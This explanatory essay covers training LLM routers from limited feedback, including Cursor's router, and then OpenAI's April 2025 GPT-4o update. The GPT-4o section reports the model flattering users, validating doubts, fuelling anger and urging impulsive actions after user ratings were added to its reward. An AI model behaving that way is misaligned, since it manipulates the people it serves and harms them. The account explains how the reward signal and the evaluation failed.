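In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router using only the result from the model it chose each time. It averaged 73.6% on familiar tasks, while two routers trained on every model's results averaged 63.7% and 65.4%. But the routers used different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding results. The researchers also went through the training prompts 100 times and drew a new choice each time, so the training data could include several models' results for the same prompt, which is rarely possible in a live service.

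Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, prove limits on a router's lost reward that are √K times as large when it sees only one of K models' results as when it sees all of them. These limits shrink with the square root of the amount of feedback, so a router that sees one of ten models' results would need feedback on ten times as many requests to get the same guarantee as a router that sees all ten. If seeing all ten results means running all ten models on each request, both routers need the same total number of scored replies.

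When Cursor launched its own router in July 2026, it said the router had learned from more than 600,000 live requests. O'Keefe and Volkov describe the data as "sampled across a range of models" but don't say whether the models were chosen at random. Users' own choices would be a poor substitute for random assignment, because about 60% of Cursor's developers mainly use one model, and those who prefer an expensive one may have harder work.

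The router sends a category of difficult work to a more expensive model only if there is about 75% confidence that the expensive model does better than the cheap one. This is a mild form of pessimism. If the two models were equally good in 20 categories, about five of those categories would still go to the expensive model by chance. Cursor tested the finished router on millions of live requests, partly because offline tests leave out the cost of switching models during a conversation. Cursor reported user satisfaction close to Fable's, one of the most expensive models, at about 60% lower cost.

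### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

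The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

Offline tests of the new model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test of ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

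This was mainly a failure of the reward signal and of evaluation, not of coverage. The A/B test used the new model itself, so it recorded the kind of replies that OpenAI was about to release. More users would only have made the misleading result more certain. If users gave a thumbs-up to 5% of honest replies and 5.5% of flattering ones, a test with 100,000 replies in each group would favour the flattering model by five standard errors.

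A longer test might have helped if OpenAI had also measured the right things. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A small live test limits how many people a bad model reaches, but if the test has no guardrail metric for the harm, the model can pass and then be released to everyone.

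OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give expert testers' judgements more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model and comment before launch.
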